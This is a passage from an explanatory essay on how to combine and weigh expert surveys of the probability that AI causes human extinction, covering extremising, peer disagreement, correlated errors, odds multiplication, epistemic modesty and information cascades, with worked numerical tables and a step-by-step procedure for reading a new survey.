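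A more basic problem is that the usual formula pushes every estimate away from 50%, so it lowers any pooled extinction risk that is below 50%, whatever the experts have learned. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that "extreme" should mean far from the base rate that everyone started with. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%.

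The same change can reverse the two-expert example. If both experts had started at 10% and moved up to 25%, each would have found evidence three to one in favour. Their combined evidence would be nine to one in favour, and the right answer would be 50%.

So anyone who wants to extremise the five experts' 3.5% first has to decide where the experts started. Measured from that starting point in log-odds, a power of 1.5 moves the pooled figure half as far again:

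| Shared starting point | Pooled estimate after extremising |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 5% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 0.7% |

Metaculus questions have a track record that can be used to choose a starting point. A version of the method that pushed forecasts away from 36% scored 0.106, better than any rule in the earlier table, though the 36% was also chosen in hindsight. Extinction has no such record, and the sceptics and concerned researchers in the institute's second project disagreed about the starting point more than about almost anything else. It is hard to believe that most of them began at 50%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5%, and extremising away from 5% hardly changes the answer. Unless someone can defend a particular starting point, it seems better not to extremise extinction estimates.

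### When one number isn't enough

Averages and the other pooling rules can hide a split in the panel. If five people say 0.1% and five say 50%, the mean and the median (halfway between the two middle answers) are both 25%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3%. The median is also very unstable here, since one more sceptic would lower it to 0.1% and one more pessimist would raise it to 50%. An honest report would give each cluster's estimate, size and main reasons. Pooling within each cluster is still reasonable, because the differences between people who broadly agree about how the danger works may be mostly noise.

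Answers in real surveys are usually spread out rather than split into two groups. The middle half of the answers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey ran from 1% to 25%. The writer Hanania argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but these figures show a field unable to agree on anything. He is right that there is no consensus to adopt. But one of his readers replied that policy should be very similar whether the chance of human extinction is 2% or 17%, since in either case the aim should be to make it far smaller.

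The reader's point holds for cheap policies but not for expensive ones. All four ways of pooling the five experts' estimates put the risk above 0.1%, the threshold for the $10 billion safety rule. But the threshold for the $400 billion version was 4%. The mean and the median are above that, while the geometric mean and its extremised version are not, so a government's decision would depend on which formula it chose.

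For a choice like this, made once with no chance to learn more, a policymaker needs only the pooled probability to weigh costs against benefits. If the policymaker believes that one expert is right but can't tell which, that probability should be the mean of the experts' estimates, because a policy's expected benefit rises in proportion to the probability. If the policymaker thinks the experts differ mostly because they use small numbers carelessly, the median or the geometric mean is better.

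The spread of estimates matters when there is time to find out more. The $400 billion rule would cut the risk of a $100 trillion loss by a tenth. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, adopting the rule now has an expected net benefit of $922 billion, based on the mean estimate of 13.2%. If a study could first reveal which expert was right, the government would adopt the rule only if the answer was 5%, 10% or 50%, and the expected net benefit would rise to $1,060 billion. The study would be worth up to $138 billion, as long as the delay did no harm. If all five experts had said 13.2%, the mean would have been the same but the study would have been worth nothing.

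A spread also helps people who have to plan for the pooled figure being wrong. They might prefer a rule that they can tighten or repeal, or agree in advance which test result would make them act. Organisers can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the anonymous individual answers, as the 2022 tournament did, along with the median, the mean and the quartiles. Readers who dislike the organisers' formula can then combine the answers in another way.

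## How far one's own credence should move

Nora thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. She then reads that a survey of a hundred experts produced a central figure of 10%. According to the argument's fourth premise, she should move toward 10%, but the premise doesn't specify how far. Suppose for now that the survey asked about the same event and deadline, and that the respondents fairly represent their field.

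### Deferring completely

Deferring completely to an expert about a claim *A* means satisfying

P(*A* | the expert's credence in *A* is *x*) = *x*

for every value of *x*. The philosopher Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of his local weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, so is his. To defer like this, he has to think that she is calibrated and that he knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. If Nora thought that only 3% of the disasters to which such experts give a 10% chance ever happen, she should move to 3% on hearing their figure. She would be learning from them without deferring completely.

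Almost nobody deserves complete deference whatever probability they report. Elga would stop trusting his forecaster if she were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow. Similarly, if a survey of AI researchers produced a median existential risk estimate of 99.99%, most readers would sooner suspect the survey than adopt the number.

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes "database experts", whom we trust for what they know, from "analyst experts", whom we trust for how well they weigh evidence, though we may trust one person for both. An employee who has seen the test results of an unreleased AI model is a database expert, while a superforecaster with no inside knowledge is closer to an analyst expert. If the employee reasons badly about probabilities, Nora should want the test results rather than the employee's estimate. If the superforecaster knows less than Nora does, she should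 want to know what the superforecaster would conclude from Nora's evidence.

Elga has a formula for an advisor whose judgment is excellent but whose information is incomplete. Let *Q* be the advisor's credences and *X* the information that only the reader has. The reader should then satisfy

P(*A* | the advisor has credences *Q*) = *Q*(*A* | *X*).

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that the clouds have been seeded. Someone who defers to her but knows about the seeding should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about it too. Surveys similarly go out of date as new evidence arrives. Someone who defers to LEAP's experts in 2030, after several years of rapid AI progress, should use the 5% chance of an AI catastrophe they gave for that scenario, not their overall 2%.

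No one can defer completely to two experts who disagree. Suppose one expert tells Nora that extinction has a 2% chance and the other says 20%. To defer completely to both, she would need a credence of 2% and a credence of 20% at the same time after hearing them.

She might instead plan to defer completely to either expert if she hears only that one, and to take a fixed weighted average if she hears both. That sounds modest enough, but it is inconsistent too, unless she is sure that the experts will agree. Let *X* and *Y* be their credences, and *w* the weight on *X*, somewhere between 0 and 1. After hearing only *X*, her credence has to equal the average of the credences she might reach on hearing *Y* as well, so

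*X* = *wX* + (1 − *w*)E(*Y* | *X*),

which simplifies to E(*Y* | *X*) = *X*. In other words, whatever one expert says, she must expect the other to say the same on average. By the same reasoning, E(*X* | *Y*) = *Y*. It follows that E(*X*²), E(*XY*) and E(*Y*²) are all equal, so the average of (*X* − *Y*)² is zero, and the experts never disagree. In practice, someone who hears an unusually high estimate from one expert should expect a lower one from the next. To combine the two, Nora needs to know something about how their evidence overlaps, and their probabilities alone don't contain that information.

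### When equals disagree

Most philosophical work on disagreement concerns a simpler case, in which a person disagrees with an epistemic peer, someone they consider about as likely to be right as they are.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that he and four friends are splitting a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20% tip. He does the sum in his head and is confident that each share is $43, while a friend who did the same is confident that it is $45. In their many past dinners, each was right in about half of their disagreements, and neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than usual. He should become less confident in $43, and he thinks he should give the two answers roughly equal credence. The same goes for two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same data and arrive at a 55% and a 45% chance of rain.

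If anyone will act on Nora's number, it doesn't help her much to reply that evidence as complicated as the evidence about extinction permits several reasonable credences, so that she can keep her 1% and the experts can keep their 10%. Christensen answers this reply with two doctors who disagree about a very sick patient. One gives a 65% chance to a theory that calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment, and the other gives it 35%, because they weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently. It would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that 35% is just as well supported and then order the painful treatment because he happens to have arrived at 65%. Extinction estimates, like the doctor's, can affect what happens to other people.

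Elga defends the equal weight view, on which people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. In his main argument, two friends watch horse races and judge which horse won. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is entitled to be 70% sure that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30, and would conclude that she is the better judge. But nobody has checked the results, and comparing her answers with her friend's can't show that she is better, even if she is.

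Under the equal weight view, how far people should move toward someone who disagrees depends on how likely they would have thought themselves to be right, before working through the question, if this kind of disagreement arose. They therefore don't have to split the difference with everyone. If two friends calculate an equal share of a modest dinner bill, and one gets $28 and the other $280, the first can reasonably trust her own answer, because she could have said in advance that when a friend's answer strikes her as insane, the friend has usually made the mistake. Someone who thinks that AI extinction is absurd might dismiss a survey on the same grounds. But some researchers find an estimate of 0.01% just as absurd, and Elga points out that when each side finds the other's answer insane, neither may have this reason to favor its own.

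A more serious worry is that equal weight would force people to give up their views on nearly everything controversial. Elga replies that people seldom regard their opponents as peers in the relevant sense. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Since Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann also sets aside her views on all the related questions, too little of her moral outlook remains for there to be a fact about how reliable she considers Beth.

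The sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project were rather like Ann and Beth. They disagreed about the risk, but also about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. This reply may explain why neither side had to change its view, but it is much less useful to a newcomer like Nora. If she has no settled views on how fast AI will improve or how hard it is to control, she has no grounds for thinking the experts are wrong about either.

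Kelly argues against the equal weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, saying that the original evidence still counts after people learn what others concluded from it. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20%. The first reaches 20%, and the second misreads the evidence and reaches 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly accepts that the first may have to move a little, but finds it implausible that she should move as far as the second. After they share their conclusions, their evidence consists of the two opinions and everything they had studied before, and it would be strange if the opinions made the rest irrelevant.

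He also thinks that the equal weight view makes reasonable belief too easy to acquire. If the evidence supports 30% and two people carelessly arrive at 70% and 90%, the view implies that they can reach a reasonable belief by averaging their answers to 80%. This is a realistic danger in a small field whose members mostly talk to one another. If two researchers have overestimated a risk, finding that they roughly agree doesn't make their estimates any better supported.

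Kelly and the defenders of equal weight agree that someone with nothing to go on except other people's opinions should rely on those opinions. Suppose Nora and Sam both put the risk at 1%, Nora after a year of studying AI risk and Sam because the number sounded small. Sam has almost no evidence for his number, so on either view he should move most of the way to the survey's 10%. Under equal weight, Nora should move to 9.9% if she counts all 100 respondents as peers and takes 10% as their average, since her own view is only one of 101. If she treats the whole survey as the opinion of a single peer, she should move to 5.5%. On Kelly's view she can stay closer to 1% than equal weight would allow, provided that her year of study led her to assess the evidence correctly.

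Nora can't tell whether she meets that condition by rechecking her reasoning, because mistaken reasoning usually looks sound to the person who made it. Kelly's account may be right about which beliefs the evidence supports, but it doesn't help her much to decide how far to move. For that, she needs to estimate how reliable she and the experts are, and how much the experts' mistakes have in common.

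### What a hundred experts are worth

A simple Bayesian model makes those judgments explicit. Let *L* be the log-odds of extinction that somebody would reach if they had all the evidence now available and weighed it perfectly. Each expert's log-odds equal *L* plus an error. The errors average zero and all have the same variance, σ². Any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, because the experts have read the same papers and may share the same blind spots. The variance of the error in the average of *n* experts' log-odds is

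σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

If the experts were independent, it would be σ²/*n*. The panel is therefore worth

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With ρ = 0.3, a panel of 100 is worth 100/30.7, or about 3.3. A panel of 1,000 is also worth about 3.3, and no panel can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 3.33. Individual quirks cancel out as a panel grows, but a mistake that everyone shares remains in the average however many people organisers survey.

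Now suppose that Nora is as accurate as one expert, that her error is independent of all of theirs, and that before anyone gave an estimate she had no reason to favour any value of *L* over another (a flat prior). The best combination weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Her 1% is −4.60 in log-odds and the survey's 10% is −2.20, so the combined figure is

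(−4.60 + 3.26 × −2.20) / 4.26 = −2.76,

which is about 6%. (This treats the survey's central figure as the average of the experts' log-odds, which a median will only approximate.) The result depends on which assumptions she changes:

| Assumption changed | Combined figure |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.0% |
| 10 experts instead of 100 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 experts | 6.0% |
| ρ = 0 (experts fully independent) | 9.8% |
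| ρ = 0.1 | 8.1% |
| ρ = 0.7 | 4.0% |
| ρ = 1 (all experts make the same error) | 3.2% |
| Nora's estimate a quarter as precise as an expert's | 8.6% |
| Nora's estimate four times as precise | 2.9% |
| Nora's error also has a correlation of 0.3 with each expert's | 9.8% |
| A prior centred on 0.1%, worth as much as one expert | 2.8% |

The number of experts hardly matters, so a survey of thousands shouldn't impress us too much. The experts' independence from one another matters far more, and so does Nora's independence from them. If she has read what they have read and is as prone to the mistakes they share, she is in effect one more member of the panel and should move to 9.8%. Her own view deserves special weight only if she reached it by a different route, and most people who follow the public debate about AI haven't.

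Nora might choose the low prior in the last row because she thinks people who study a danger tend to overrate it. But if her 1% already reflects that suspicion, using it again to set the prior would count it twice.

The value of ρ is the hardest input to defend. Measuring how people's errors are correlated requires knowing the right answers, which nobody does for extinction, but questions that have already resolved offer some guidance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both thought it very unlikely that AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, so they seem to have shared a mistake about how fast AI would improve. If that mistake also affects their estimates of danger, ρ could well be above 0.3 for surveys about AI. It may be lower for hazards whose specialists use quite different methods.

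Even if all the assumptions are right, 6% is only the middle of a distribution. Given how widely estimates vary, a typical individual's error could plausibly be a factor of ten in the odds. If so, after combining the two sources, Nora should think it as likely as not that the fully informed figure lies between about 3% and 12%. In percentage points, the distribution stretches further above 6% than below it, so its mean is about 9%. If she has to act on one probability, she should use the mean. Uncertainty about a small probability tends to raise it, so doubts about the experts' accuracy aren't a reason to go lower.

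### When agreement pushes people further

In that model, Nora ends up between 1% and 10% unless her prior pulls her outside that range. Averaging also keeps the result within the range of the opinions being averaged, which can't be right in general. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, borrow a case from Christensen in which a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage, and an equally qualified colleague who has worked it out independently is 96% sure. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident. But the colleague's opinion should make the doctor more confident, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if both had reached the same wrong answer.

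Their rule, which they call Upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), multiplies the two people's odds. If one has a credence of *p* and the other *q*, both should move to

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

For the two doctors, the formula gives 99.9%. Two people who are each 80% sure that the same horse won a race should both move to 94%. George Boole had already published the formula in 1857. Easwaran and colleagues offer it as a shortcut for people who can't do the full Bayesian calculation, which would require opinions in advance about everything a peer might say. The shortcut agrees with the full calculation when two conditions both hold: each person's credence provides separate evidence, and a peer is *q*/(1 − *q*) times as likely to report a credence of *q* if the claim is true as if it is false. A peer's credence of 50% is then no reason to change one's own.

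Multiplying the odds gives a strange result for extinction. Nora's odds are 1 to 99 and an expert's are 1 to 9, so the product is 1 to 891. Nora would lower her probability from 1% to about 0.1% after learning that someone who has studied the subject thinks extinction is ten times as likely as she does.

As with extremising, the trouble comes from treating 50% as everyone's starting point. Easwaran and colleagues allow for other neutral points, and dividing the product by the odds at the shared starting point gives very different answers:

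| Credence that both people started from | Nora's credence after updating |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 53% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

If Nora and the expert both started from 1%, Nora has found no evidence that changes her estimate, so she adopts the expert's 10%. If they both started from 0.1% instead, each has found evidence of danger, and their combined evidence puts the probability of extinction slightly above 50%.

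Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain when this kind of multiplication is appropriate. Building on work by Franz Dietrich, they show that for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Suppose two people begin with no idea how biased a coin is. One sees six heads and four tails, and the other sees three heads and seven tails in separate tosses. Multiplying their probabilities for each possible bias gives the same opinion as that of someone who saw all twenty tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg say laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts without hearing the experts' evidence.

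If both people had watched the same ten tosses, multiplying would count every toss twice. In a survey of a hundred experts, the error is far larger. If everyone started at 1% and all the experts now say 10%, each expert contributes a factor of 11 to the odds, and multiplying these factors makes extinction practically certain. If everyone started at 50%, the same survey makes extinction practically impossible. Nobody should believe either result, because the experts don't have a hundred separate bodies of evidence.

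The correlated-errors model approximates most surveys about AI better than the multiplicative rule, which suits people with separate private information, such as employees of rival companies.

### Modesty and its critics

People in and around the effective altruism movement debate the same question under the name "epistemic modesty". *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), by the doctor and researcher Gregory Lewis, defends a strong version, arguing that in most cases people should pay very little attention to which view they find most convincing and should adopt the view that an idealised group of experts would reach. If Nora knew that someone with her training disagreed with a hundred experts, and didn't know that this person was herself, she would bet on the experts.

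Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this attitude in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. His argument is based on incentives. An ordinary person shouldn't expect to estimate a large company's value better than the stock market does, because anyone who did could get rich by trading, and the trades would correct the price. But he thought he could tell that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight, although its board included respected economists. The board members didn't personally gain from getting policy right, and an outsider who spotted the mistake couldn't profit by correcting it. He considered himself vindicated when the bank changed course and the economy improved.

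By Yudkowsky's test, surveys about extinction look more like the Bank of Japan than the stock market, because nobody earns anything by correcting a bad estimate and no outcome will embarrass the people who gave it. This is a good reason to doubt that any expert consensus is as reliable as a market price. It doesn't show that Nora can do better, since she has no more incentive to be accurate than the experts do, and usually less time to spend on the question.

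Yudkowsky uses his argument to defend a far higher estimate than most surveys produce, but someone who dismisses the danger could also use it to ignore the same surveys, and at least one of them must be badly wrong. People who are right to trust themselves over the experts and people who are wrong to do so tend to feel equally sure, so a general policy of self-trust will produce many errors along with the occasional success. Yudkowsky answers that people should learn to tell the cases apart, and shouldn't throw away good judgment because others have bad judgment. That seems right for people who can check their judgment against results, as investors can, but it is harder to apply when there are no results to check.

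Modesty is also difficult in practice, because someone has to choose the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Respondents at the 2026 summit on existential security gave 25%, but for an event that also included permanent disempowerment. A modest reader has to use her own judgment to decide who is best informed, and depending on her choice, she could justify adopting almost any of these figures. She can reduce the problem by weighting the groups instead of picking one, but then her weights largely determine the answer.

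People who think we should usually move towards those who disagree with us have a reason to be less sure of that view, because many excellent philosophers reject it. In an interview with the philosophy site 3:16 AM, David Christensen said he was considerably less confident in the view than he would be if all good epistemologists shared it, but probably still a bit more confident than the view itself allows.

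### Estimates that echo one another

If everyone moves towards other people's views, those views become less informative. Suppose researchers announce, one after another, whether they think a danger is serious. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, and each has heard all the earlier announcements. If the first two agree, a third whose evidence points the other way should side with them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth and everyone after that should do the same, whatever their own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

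A group in a cascade can easily be wrong even though everyone in it reasons correctly. If people follow their own evidence when it exactly balances what they have heard, such a group eventually settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If a hundred people with the same evidence had announced their views simultaneously, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. An observer who sees a hundred matching announcements can't tell whether they reflect a hundred pieces of evidence or two.

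Numerical estimates carry more information than a yes or no, so they don't usually produce a complete cascade, but averaging them can still count one person's reasoning many times. Suppose a prominent researcher arrives at 10% on her own, and four colleagues each arrive at 1% on their own. All four then hear her figure, move halfway towards it in log-odds, and publish 3.2%. Averaging the five published figures in log-odds gives 4.1%, whereas averaging the five original estimates would have given 1.6%. Moving halfway may have been sensible for each colleague, but it gives the prominent researcher's reasoning 60% of the weight in the average instead of 20%.

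Anchoring, the tendency for a number to pull later estimates towards it even if it is irrelevant, is a different problem because it doesn't depend on anybody deciding to trust anybody else. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. If an irrelevant number can do this, a number from a well-known philosopher probably can too.

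These problems affect any collection of existential risk estimates. Aird (2020) compiled a public database of them, sorted by hazard. The estimates of total risk include the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six by 2120, his colleague Will MacAskill's 1% for the 21st century, and the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds that present civilisation won't survive to 2100. Eight of the total-risk estimates can be converted to a common period, and their mean is about 18% per century. However, they don't all concern the same event, and according to a note in the database, the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people had probably seen one another's figures or discussed them at length. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the eight would be about as informative as two and a half independent estimates.

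Michael Aird thought the exercise worthwhile anyway. In online discussions he argued that specialists are fairly confident that some risks are much larger than others, and that most people, including many policymakers, don't know this. Ord, for example, put the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten and the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million, a 100,000-fold difference. Even if both numbers are off by a factor of ten in the directions that shrink the gap, someone deciding which risk to work on would learn a lot from the comparison. But Aird also worried that if researchers adjust to existing estimates before trying to work out their own, the field will lose whatever they might have discovered. Another participant in the discussion thought that surveying people who hadn't researched the question at length added almost nothing, since most would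 make up a number when asked.

The entries vary a good deal in how seriously their authors meant them. Paul Christiano said he had made up his 10% figure and would give different numbers in a second interview. James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% in a response to Ord, mainly to show how far they disagreed, and added that nobody should take his estimates very seriously. A reader who averaged the entries without reading these notes would be treating both figures as serious estimates.

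The usual remedy is for people to report their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe based only on their own reasoning. For example, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI systems that work against humans at about 5%, and said elsewhere that this was his opinion before updating on other people's views. Someone else can then combine his figure with others without counting anybody's reasoning twice. Shah can still use his adjusted credence when making decisions.

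Separating independent impressions from adjusted credences requires people to keep both numbers in mind and say which one they are giving. Few entries in Aird's database include that information. The separation is also never complete, because someone who has spent years among worried colleagues can set aside their estimates but not everything they taught her. So independent impressions still have correlated errors, though fewer than adjusted credences do.

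### Reading a new survey

The following procedure puts these considerations in order. The example uses the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which had a median of 10%, and Nora again starts with a credence of 1% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

1. **Record an estimate before looking at the result.** Nora writes down 1%, the event, the deadline and her main reasons. This protects her somewhat from anchoring, and it shows her later how much she moved. If she already knows the result, she can at least write down what her own reasons would support without it.

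2. **Match the event and the deadline.** The survey asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. If Nora guesses that half of the probability is for extinction and that four fifths of that falls before 2100, the 10% becomes 4%. She should also check what the respondents assumed about everyone else's behaviour. One of Hanania's readers points out that some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Their low figures are no argument against regulation if they depend on it.

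3. **Correct for selection.** Nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the median among everyone invited would be at about the 37th percentile of the answers received, which is probably close to 5%. Matching the event and deadline then brings that down to 2%.

4. **Judge how much evidence the respondents share.** With 1,580 respondents, a correlation of 0.1 would make the survey worth about ten independent experts, and a correlation of 0.7 would make it worth about 1.4. Nora should ask the same question about herself. If she formed her 1% by reading the same people, she should give it less weight.

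5. **Update in log-odds, and do it more than once.** Since several of her inputs are guesses, she should repeat the calculation with different ones. These results assume that she is as accurate as one expert and independent of the rest:

| How she adjusts the survey's 10% | Survey worth 1.4 experts | Survey worth 10 experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Matched for event and deadline (4%) | 2.3% | 3.5% |
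| Matched and corrected for selection (2%) | 1.5% | 1.9% |

6. **Keep the range.** Nora's results run from 1.5% to 8.2%. Reporting only the middle would hide the fact that they depend on guesses about what the respondents meant and who didn't reply. For a decision like the $10 billion safety rule, where the threshold was 0.1%, the whole range points the same way and she can stop. For the $400 billion version, with its threshold of 4%, it doesn't, and she has to find out more.

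In the table, matching the survey's question to her own changes the answer by about a factor of two, as much as any plausible correlation between the experts does. Correlations are almost impossible to measure, but organisers could settle much of the uncertainty about the question by asking respondents separately about extinction and disempowerment, each with a date.
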